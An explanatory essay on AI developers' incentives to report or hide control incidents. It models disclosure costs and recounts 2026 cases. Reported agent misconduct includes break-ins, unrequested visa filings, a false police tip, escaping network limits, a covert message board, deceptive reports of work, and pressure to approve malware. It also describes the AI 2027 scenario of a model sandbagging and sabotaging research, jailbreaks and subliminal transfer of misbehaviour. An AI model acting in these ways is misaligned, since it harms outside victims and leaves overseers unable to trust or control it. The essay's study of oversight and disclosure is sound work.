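# Why AI developers might hide incidents that could cost them a whole model family, and what could make them report

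## What counts as an AI incident, and who can withdraw a model over it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. Most of the incidents that made news in 2026 involved agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal using tools such as a web browser or a command line, working for long stretches with little supervision. Developers test these models in closed environments before selling access to them. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that between July and September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that a model under test had broken into another organisation's systems.

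The developer usually learns of such an event first and may lose a great deal by reporting it. A customer or government could respond by demanding that the developer withdraw the model, and perhaps every other model it built in the same way. Withdrawal here means taking a model or a group of related models out of service, whether the developer chooses to or is forced to. No developer is known to have withdrawn a whole group because one model in it attempted a takeover, so predictions about how companies would behave under that threat have to rely on smaller cases.

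### Acting alone, or under someone else's control

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order directed them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

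Their central term is the control incident. One occurs when an agent does something significant and uninstructed that undermines the rules or safeguards its operator relies on to limit the task or keep humans in charge. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in National Law Review, gives examples that don't involve hacking, such as moving physical equipment without authority, contacting outsiders and making unapproved payments. An incident doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company, so an agent that disabled its own monitoring on a sealed test machine would qualify. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

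The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary told the agent to take it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. A jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards, also originates with a person. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts both with an Anthropic test model whose job was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load. Without anyone hacking it or asking it to, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them.

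NIST had proposed broader categories earlier in the year, in slides for a May workshop. One category covered attacks on AI systems and another covered harm from their "misuse or malfunction", which grouped a criminal's use of a model with a model's own failure. The agency may still organise its general handbook on incident response that way, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The distinction between misuse and malfunction matters more for withdrawal, because a developer can often respond to a jailbreak with a better filter, whereas a model that oversteps unprompted raises doubts about what its training produced.

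Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic told several of its models to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden string, a standard test of hacking skill. A misunderstanding with the firm running the tests had left the machines connected to the live internet, and the models broke into three real organisations. They had been told to attack, but not to attack those targets. Since the agencies count limits that an operator leaves implicit, the episode probably qualifies, but a developer could argue in good faith that the fault lay in the set-up. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that the definition is too narrow because it leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked, which can do their victims just as much damage.

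### Why one model's behaviour casts doubt on its relatives

A model family is a set of models that share a base model or a training recipe, and a flaw in either can turn up in all of them. Developers usually train a large base model on enormous amounts of text, at great expense, and then adapt it by further training into several products. They may also use a large model's output to train a smaller one.

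The inheritance can be hard to detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model came to favour owls too, but the effect disappeared when the two models started from different base models. They got a similar result with a model they had first trained to misbehave. That result is more worrying, because a developer screening the numbers for bad content would have found nothing.

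The October guidance advises operators to look for the same failure in similar agents after an incident, pause those agents, and check key facts with humans and with models from outside the family.

Still, an incident in one model is a reason to test related models but doesn't prove that they share the fault, because models from one developer can differ a good deal on the trait in question. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more likely than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through the software it depends on). Anthropic likewise describes its newer models as less prone to destructive actions than Mythos 5, which last summer invented false identities to press a person into approving malware. Outsiders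 often cannot tell which products share a base unless the developer tells them, so the company with the most to lose from a family-wide withdrawal also has the best evidence of which models belong to the family.

### Who can take a model out of service

The developer has the simplest way to withdraw a model. It runs the servers, or controls the licence under which others run them, and can switch the model off within hours. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

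Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell other firms' models and can stop offering them. Their contracts with developers are mostly private, so it is hard to know on what grounds a host could drop a model against its developer's wishes. Large customers can cancel or point their software at a competitor. The US Department of Defense went further in February 2026, when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift contract limits on using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The dispute was over contract terms rather than an incident, but it affected the whole company, not just one model.

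The US government has no statute written for recalling AI models. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers may submit models for classified testing before release, for up to 30 days, and the Brennan Center interprets the scheme as letting them release a model even if officials object. The government can, however, use export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, including those inside the United States. A company that could verify its users' nationality might comply with an export control order and keep serving Americans.

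The route is more direct in the European Union. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a formal dialogue, in which the provider can offer binding commitments. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Because Article 93 refers to "the model" in the singular, the Commission would presumably have to make its case against each member of a family separately.

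Some demands already go well beyond these powers. In October 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for the whole current generation of open-ended agents to be taken off the market, whoever made them, and compared them to cars with defective brakes. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) cites incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic as grounds.

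### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, with fewer safeguards. On June 12, a government order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It was the first known use of those controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

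CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and two models from OpenAI. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in that result. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the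 time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

This falls short of a family-wide withdrawal in several ways. The complaint was about what people could get the model to do, which is not a control incident under the October definition. The order covered two products on one base and left Anthropic's other models on sale, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the company said could do the same thing. Officials reasoning from a shared fault would have gone further. Still, the episode must affect any developer deciding what to disclose, because one letter, prompted by another company's findings, took Anthropic's newest model away from all its customers three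 days after launch.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved a model because of the model's own conduct, without being ordered to. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, including false accounts of what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

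But no customer had the model, so there was nothing to withdraw. OpenAI did not announce a withdrawal of GPT-6 Astra, a related model it had already released, and kept refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The result for OpenAI was a delay, as a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on November 17, less than two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

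Another OpenAI decision that month came closer in breadth. After a separate incident on September 20, the company stopped training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it had added further precautions. It chose which models to pause by capability, not shared ancestry, and by mid-November it had resumed training with internet access cut off.

### Who learns what, and when

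The September 20 incident also shows how quickly news of misbehaviour can travel. An agent in training, which should have had no internet access, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The first trace was a record on OpenAI's own machines. An automated monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, and the public learned of the incident on September 25.

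A slower case began on July 18, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company did not notice the tip for 72 days, a period called the detection lag, which runs from an event to the developer's discovery of it. It told the police in early October, and the story became public on October 9. The time from discovery to telling those affected is the notification lag. A developer cannot report an incident before noticing it, though better monitors can shorten the detection lag. Once it has noticed, it largely chooses how soon to tell those affected.

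Knowledge of an incident spreads through the company in stages. Engineers and the safety team see the logs and begin an investigation. Lawyers tend to get involved early. The summary in National Law Review advises companies to run such investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege (the right to keep dealings with a lawyer out of court) protects the findings. Senior executives get involved when someone has to approve a restart, since the October guidance allows one only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk. It also asks for a written record of that decision. Directors mostly know what executives tell them.

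Regulators, affected organisations and the public usually learn of an incident last, and often have only the developer's account of it. Some laws require developers to report incidents to government. Voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA ask for public disclosure "as early as feasible", where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Occasionally an affected organisation discloses an incident first. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion about a week before OpenAI acknowledged that its own system was responsible.

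The hardest case is deciding whether to withdraw a valuable model when the evidence against it is incomplete, and no company has publicly faced it. The best-known treatment is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues. In it, a company called OpenBrain relies on its newest system, Agent-4, for most of its research. Safety staff notice that Agent-4 does better on certain safety tasks after they add random noise to its internal workings, as if it had been holding back. They find other evidence against the model, but none of it is conclusive. A whistleblower leaks a memo to the press, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is about two months behind.

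The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on with some quick fixes. The warning signs disappear but the fault remains, which eventually leads to human extinction. In the other, OpenBrain isolates Agent-4, confirms that it has been sabotaging the research, and shuts it down. The company then returns to the previous model, Agent-3, rather than giving up its models altogether.

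## When does hiding an incident cost a developer less than reporting it?

The committee in *AI 2027* decided what to do with Agent-4 after a whistleblower had already gone to the press. A developer that has just found an incident in its own logs still has to decide whether to tell anyone. If we treat the company as a single decision-maker that cares only about money, that choice depends on whether reporting or hiding has the lower expected cost. Real companies contain people with consciences and people who disagree, so this comparison can't predict what a particular company will do, but it does show whether the threat of withdrawal encourages reporting or hiding.

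### Comparing the two costs

The comparison uses six quantities:

- W is the developer's loss if it has to withdraw the model or family, mainly lost sales and the cost of a replacement.
- a is the chance that a self-report (a developer's disclosure of its own incident before anyone else reveals it) leads to withdrawal.
- R is the fines and liability that follow a report.
- p is the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway.
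- b is the chance of withdrawal if it does come out.
- F is the extra penalty for having hidden it, including the damage to the developer's reputation for honesty.

A developer that reports pays R for certain and loses W with probability a, so its expected cost is aW + R. A developer that hides pays nothing unless the incident comes out. If that happens, it loses W with probability b and pays F as well. Its expected cost is therefore p(bW + F), and hiding is cheaper when

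p < (aW + R) / (bW + F)

The right-hand side is a threshold. If the chance of exposure is lower than the threshold, a developer that cares only about money will hide. (A developer caught hiding would normally owe R too. Counting it would lower the thresholds below by less than 0.03, so the formula leaves it out.)

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, so outsiders are twice as likely to force a withdrawal if they learn that the company kept quiet. Let R be $0.1 billion and F $1 billion. If one model is at stake and W is $1 billion, reporting costs an average of $0.4 billion and exposure costs an average of $1.6 billion, which gives a threshold of 0.25. If a whole family is at stake and W is $20 billion, reporting costs an average of $6.1 billion and exposure $13 billion, which raises the threshold to 0.47.

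| Loss from withdrawal (W) | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost if a hidden incident comes out | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion | 0.25 |
| $5 billion | $1.6 billion | $4 billion | 0.40 |
| $20 billion | $6.1 billion | $13 billion | 0.47 |
| $100 billion | $30.1 billion | $61 billion | 0.49 |

Now suppose the developer puts the chance of exposure at 35 percent. With one model at stake, hiding the incident costs $0.56 billion on average, so the developer does better to report. With the whole family at stake, hiding the same incident costs $4.55 billion on average, which is $1.55 billion less than reporting it.

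The threshold rises because F stays fixed while W grows. When W is tiny, the choice depends almost entirely on the fines, and the threshold is close to R/F, which is 0.1 here. As W grows, the fines matter less and the threshold approaches a/b, which is 0.5. The threshold rises with W whenever a/b is larger than R/F. To bring the family's threshold back down to 0.25, F would have to be $12.4 billion. A fine at the EU ceiling of 3 percent of turnover would reach that only for a company with annual revenue above $400 billion.

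Once W is large, the ratio of a to b matters more than the size of either. Suppose withdrawing a whole family is rare, with a at 0.05 and b at 0.1. The threshold for the $20 billion family is still 0.37. If b is 0.3 and a stays at 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.16. So a developer might report even when a lot is at stake, if it expects outsiders to react mildly to a candid report and harshly to a cover-up.

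The chance of exposure, p, also varies a lot between incidents. When OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face, the victim noticed the intrusion and disclosed it first. An agent that disables its own monitoring on a sealed test machine leaves traces that only the developer can see, so the incident becomes public only if an insider talks. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2 percent chance of talking. Then p passes 0.25 once 15 people know, and 0.47 once 32 people know. A developer with a model family to protect could let about twice as many people know and still lose less by hiding the incident.

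### The harm a faulty model could still do

So far the comparison has ignored the fault itself. A developer that hides an incident may leave a dangerous model in service, and may pay for what the model does next. Let H be the expected cost to the developer of the further harm that results from hiding instead of reporting. Hiding is then cheaper only when

p < (aW + R − H) / (bW + F)

If the fault has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the developer $30 billion, H is $3 billion and the family's threshold drops from 0.47 to 0.24. If H is above $6.1 billion, reporting is cheaper even if the incident is certain to stay secret. For the single model, this is true once H is above $0.4 billion. H probably also grows with the size of the family, since a shared fault can cause harm in more places, and this offsets some of the effect of a larger W.

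But the developer doesn't bear all the harm its models cause. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) used game theory to study a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally led the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider could invest less than was best for either the industry or the market as a whole, because it did not receive the full value of the safety it paid for. Tsoy studied investment, not disclosure, but a provider deciding whether to report an incident has the same reason to give too little weight to other people's losses. If it would bear only a fifth of the $30 billion accident, H is $0.6 billion and the threshold goes back up to 0.42. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so it has reason to give the worst accidents much less weight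 than the harm they would do to the world.

Patching the model quietly, without telling outsiders that the behaviour occurred, weakens the effect of H further. If the patch cures the fault, H falls to almost nothing and the threshold returns to 0.47. If the patch only removes the symptom, the developer may believe that H is small when it isn't, which is roughly what happens to OpenBrain in the worse ending of *AI 2027*. Outside researchers might have spotted the mistake, but they don't know there is anything to examine. This seems to me the main limit on self-interest as a safeguard, because H can only change a developer's mind if the developer thinks it is large.

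### Why silence might give a developer away

An older argument in economics suggests that hiding should fail even if nobody leaks anything, because outsiders can draw conclusions from silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. They know the seller has counted them, and they can check the number for free after buying. The seller may keep quiet but not lie.

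If the seller writes "at least six" on the box, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six apples, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they should conclude that it is empty. The seller can foresee this, and so does best by giving the true number.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes the missing data are very unfavourable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

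Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes for a Stanford course, illustrates the reasoning step by step with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their average. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. The process continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by revealing it.

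If Grossman's assumptions held for AI developers, customers would assume the worst of any company that published no record of its incidents. Companies with a few minor incidents would publish so that customers didn't mistake them for companies with serious ones. Grossman deliberately chose conditions that favour concealment, with a single seller who never deals with the same buyers again, and the seller still told the truth. Under these assumptions, a law requiring disclosure would add little to a law against lying.

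### Where the argument fails

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but outsiders don't know whether an AI developer has found an incident, or whether one happened at all. Between July 18 and the end of September 2026, Anthropic published nothing about its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, because it hadn't noticed the tip. Outsiders couldn't have distinguished that silence from a cover-up, or from the silence of a company whose models had done nothing wrong.

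Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His answer, as Smith presents it, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has information, because a manager without any can't prove it. Investors therefore value a silent firm more highly than they would if they knew it was hiding something, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be treated like managers with no news.

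In the grades example, suppose half the students have no grade to reveal, nobody can tell which half, and these students would average 3.0 if graded. Smith's formula then gives a cut-off of about 2.83. Around 41 percent of students with grades fall below that and stay silent, and outsiders value every silent student at 2.83. As the share of students without grades rises, the cut-off approaches 3.0 but never reaches it, so above-average students always reveal their grades.

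In a variant with only three possible results (good, average and bad), Smith shows that an informed manager reveals good and average results and hides bad ones. Full disclosure can't last in that setting because, if every informed manager spoke, investors would take silence to mean that the manager knew nothing, and a manager with bad news would then gain by keeping quiet. This suggests that AI developers will publish clean audits and modest problems but leave out serious incidents.

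Firms can also withhold information because revealing it is costly. In a 1983 model by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia, the firm always has information but pays a fixed cost to reveal it. If revealing a grade costs the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, students below 2.6 keep quiet, and outsiders value each of them at the group's average of 2.3. A student with 2.5 stays silent because revealing the grade would leave them with only 2.2 after the cost. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the general result that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a firm reveals it.

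Both explanations apply to AI incidents. Dye defined proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could alter the firm's future earnings, which includes a report that might lead to a model's withdrawal. Reporting could also bring costs in Verrecchia's sense, such as fines, lawsuits and the exposure of details that attackers or competitors could use. Outsiders could reduce the uncertainty Dye described by finding out which developers monitor their agents closely, but this would not remove the costs of reporting.

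Managers disclose bad news more often than these theories predict, though. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that standard models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often firms forecast poor results. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price. In practice, managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue them for speaking too late. An AI developer that expects more incidents also has to consider whether people will believe its account of the next one.

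A developer could also wait before deciding whether to report, an option that the comparison of reporting and hiding leaves out. In a 2011 model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, mentioned in Smith's notes, a firm that expects public news soon has a reason to hold back its own information until it sees the news. A developer could likewise keep quiet for a few weeks to find out whether a victim or journalist had noticed anything. It could go on hiding the incident if nobody had, or otherwise rush out a statement and hope that outsiders would treat it as a self-report.

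### Lower penalties for those who come forward

One way to encourage reporting is to lower the penalty for those who report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to do this without encouraging the harm itself. Suppose a factory that spills chemicals has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught and fined $10 million, so its expected fine is $1 million. The regulator can charge any factory that reports its own spill $1 million, or very slightly less. The factory then has no reason to hide a spill, and because a spill costs it about as much as before, it has about as much reason to prevent one.

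Kaplow and Shavell identified two advantages of self-reporting. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect violators who report themselves, and those violators face a sure penalty instead of an uncertain one, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk.

This is harder to apply to withdrawal. Suppose the chance of exposure is 0.3 and the $20 billion family is at stake. Hiding then costs $3.9 billion on average, while reporting costs $6 billion even if the government waives the fine, R, entirely, because nearly all of that cost comes from the possible loss of the family. To make reporting cost no more than hiding, outsiders would have to reduce a, the chance that a report leads to withdrawal, from 0.3 to about 0.19.

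The second advantage also disappears, because a developer that reports still doesn't know whether it will lose the model family. With these figures, it has a 30 percent chance of losing the family if it reports and an 18 percent chance if it hides, so a cautious executive might consider hiding safer.

A regulator can reduce a fine without putting anyone in more danger, because a fine just moves money from the company to the government. Withdrawal, however, removes a model that may be dangerous. If regulators promise to withdraw fewer models when developers report, they will learn about more faults but leave more faulty models running. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the report itself leads to a proper fix.

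One way round the problem is to vary the scope of the withdrawal instead of its likelihood. Suppose a self-report puts only the model at fault at risk, with a loss of $1 billion, while a discovered cover-up puts the whole $20 billion family at risk. Reporting then costs $0.4 billion, exposure costs $13 billion, and the threshold falls to 0.03. I think this is the most promising idea to come from the formula. But it only works if the developer believes officials will limit the withdrawal to the model at fault, and they could hardly keep that promise if the fault turned out to come from the shared base model.

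### The option of not looking

A developer can hide only what it knows about, so besides hiding or reporting an incident, it can avoid finding out about it. It can keep few logs, leave alerts unread, or close an investigation before anyone establishes the cause.

In the example of the $20 billion family, an incident has a 0.3 chance of coming out. A developer that never noticed the incident can't owe a penalty for hiding it. If outsiders treat that developer as leniently as one that reported, the chance of withdrawal after exposure is 0.3, and ignorance costs an average of $1.83 billion per incident. Looking, finding the incident and hiding it costs $3.9 billion, and looking and reporting costs $6.1 billion. Ignorance may also lower the chance of exposure, because no insiders know about the incident and could leak it.

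Further harm changes this ranking, because a developer can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. If no quiet patch would work, looking pays once H exceeds about $4.3 billion, and the developer then does best to report what it finds. If a quiet patch would cure the fault, looking pays once H exceeds about $2.1 billion, but the cheapest course is then to patch the fault and say nothing. So with these invented figures, when a quiet patch is available, raising the stakes of an accident leads the developer to look for the fault and hide it rather than report it.

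The temptation to hide evidence is probably strongest just after a first incident. The October guidance advises checking similar agents for the same failure, which the safety team would plainly be right to do. But the check could produce a document that justifies withdrawing the whole family, when until then the evidence concerned a single model. A law that punishes only knowing concealment would increase the temptation, because a company that declined to run those tests would have a defence.

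Developers do have reasons to look for incidents. Engineers need logs to find ordinary bugs, and an agent that makes unapproved payments or deletes files is a bad product even if outsiders never hear about it. Grossman's argument may also apply better to monitoring than to incidents. A developer can show an auditor that it has monitors and that staff respond to alerts, which is much easier than proving that it has nothing to hide. Customers could then reasonably assume the worst about a company that refused to let anyone check its monitoring.

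Reporting one incident may also make it harder to stay silent later. Smith describes work by Einhorn and Ziv (2008), who assumed that a firm with information in one period is likely to have it in the next, and found that firms that disclose once tend to disclose again. An AI developer that reports a control incident has shown that its monitors can catch one. If it then reports nothing for a year, outsiders have less reason to believe that it didn't notice anything. That could be good for honesty in the long run, but a company weighing its first report might see it as another reason not to report.

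### Would a report really lead to withdrawal?

The motive to hide an incident might be weak, because a developer that intends to keep selling the model anyway has less to lose from admitting what the model did. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a developer that caught one of its models trying to escape might not withdraw it. This view of developers is more pessimistic than the fear that they will hide incidents, but it weakens the case for expecting concealment.

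Suppose a is 0.02 instead of 0.3. Reporting an incident in the $20 billion family then costs $0.5 billion on average, down from $6.1 billion. If b is still 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.04 and the developer will nearly always report. If outsiders are just as relaxed about cover-ups, so that b is also 0.02, the threshold is 0.36. But hiding can then save the developer at most $0.5 billion, so a modest increase in F would be enough to make it report.

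Some of the evidence from 2026 supports Shlegeris. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition whose signatories, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledged that no single lab could afford to slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition was about the pace of development, not withdrawing models, but a company that can't afford to slow down can presumably afford even less to withdraw its main product. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but the model was unreleased, so this cost much less than withdrawing a released one would have.

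However, *a* covers withdrawals forced on the developer, while Shlegeris's argument is about what the developer would do by choice. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a government order, and the same competitive pressure could lead to more such orders. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose the restraint they felt unable to exercise alone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If governments agree, a developer's own reluctance to withdraw a model will matter less.

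The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, which also suggests that W may be smaller than the figure for a permanent withdrawal. If the $20 billion were a year's sales, an 18-day suspension would cost just under $1 billion, plus any sales lost from customers who left for good, and the threshold would be back near 0.25.

The decision depends on the developer's own estimate of a on the day it finds the incident, and executives who remember losing a new product three days after launch may guess high. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent and the whole $20 billion is at stake, hiding is cheaper under the invented figures even if a is only slightly above 0.06.

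## What have AI companies reported late, played down or quietly patched?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each had real incidents to report or keep quiet about. Published dates show roughly how long each company took to notice what its model had done and to tell anyone, but not why it took that long. A company that takes a month to tell a victim may be hiding something, or its investigators may still be working out what happened.

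The table keeps the detection lag apart from the notification lag. Figures marked "est." are worked out from the dates around them.

| Incident | Who found it | Detection lag | Notification lag | Company's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days | Same day; public a day later | "Unprecedented cyber incident" |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board, May–July | Outside researchers; OpenAI has given no date | Unclear | Weeks, according to Reuters' sources | Misalignment, similar to cases already shared |
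| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal, June 18 | OpenAI | Up to 67 days (est.) | About a month | Actions "we did not intend" |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies, May | Unclear | About two months (est.) | Nearly two months to the public | Part of a test of hacking skill |
| Meta model breaks into another company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | "Misconfiguration" during testing |
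| Anthropic models break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest (est.) | Unclear | Test machines wrongly left online |
| Anthropic test model files 20 visa applications, May and August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Model found the real form after a practice page failed |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip, July 18 | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days | "Misbehavior" that new training should reduce |

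### Slow to notice and slow to tell

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is mainly a case of slow detection. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. According to the Associated Press, the tip had gone to spam and never reached the police, so nobody outside the company was likely to report it. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the nine days between Anthropic finding the tip and telling the police.

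Anthropic also found its three break-ins by going back through old records. It reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, which test what a model can do, and published the result on July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The runs dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's admission may well have prompted the search. Anthropic's model filed some of the visa applications in May and more in August, so either nobody at the company noticed the first batch or whatever staff did about it failed to prevent the second.

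Google's case looks more like slow notification. Irregular, a start-up that tests models' hacking skills, ran the evaluations in which models from Meta and Google attacked real companies. Meta disclosed its case on August 5, and Irregular's spokesperson said it involved the same test-environment problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google confirmed its own case on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google stayed silent for nearly two months, which would mean the company knew by late July, about when Anthropic went public.

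Similar incidents therefore came to light seven weeks apart, and the last came out only because a newspaper called. Google may have told the three companies privately much sooner, which would make its public silence less serious. But until the last incident became public, Google could look like a firm with no bad news, as in Dye's model.

The Australian case combines both kinds of delay. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Medicare statistics, which held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, so OpenAI must have known by about August 24.

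Albanese complained that the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Waiting for the investigation could plausibly explain a month's delay, but a company that had hoped the matter would go away would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which is true without the internal messages.

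### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in, measured from when it recognised that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and said the company didn't know which model was behind it. On July 19 a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own research systems. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. The credentials matched ones Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

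The agents had been misbehaving for much longer, however. In the technical report that it published on August 26, OpenAI lists earlier signs:

- On May 26, an internal team saw an agent taking part in an improvised message board on a company server and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
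- On July 5, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI later established that its own agents had done so.

OpenAI took the server offline and on July 6 told the server's maker about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet.

The June and July events would probably count as control incidents under the guidance that US agencies issued in October. OpenAI reported the software flaw promptly but said nothing in public about the behaviour that had exposed it until after the break-in. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant. If that is right, the monitoring worked, and the problem was poor judgement rather than slow detection or notification. A deadline for reporting "serious" incidents does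 little when the people on call decide that an incident isn't serious.

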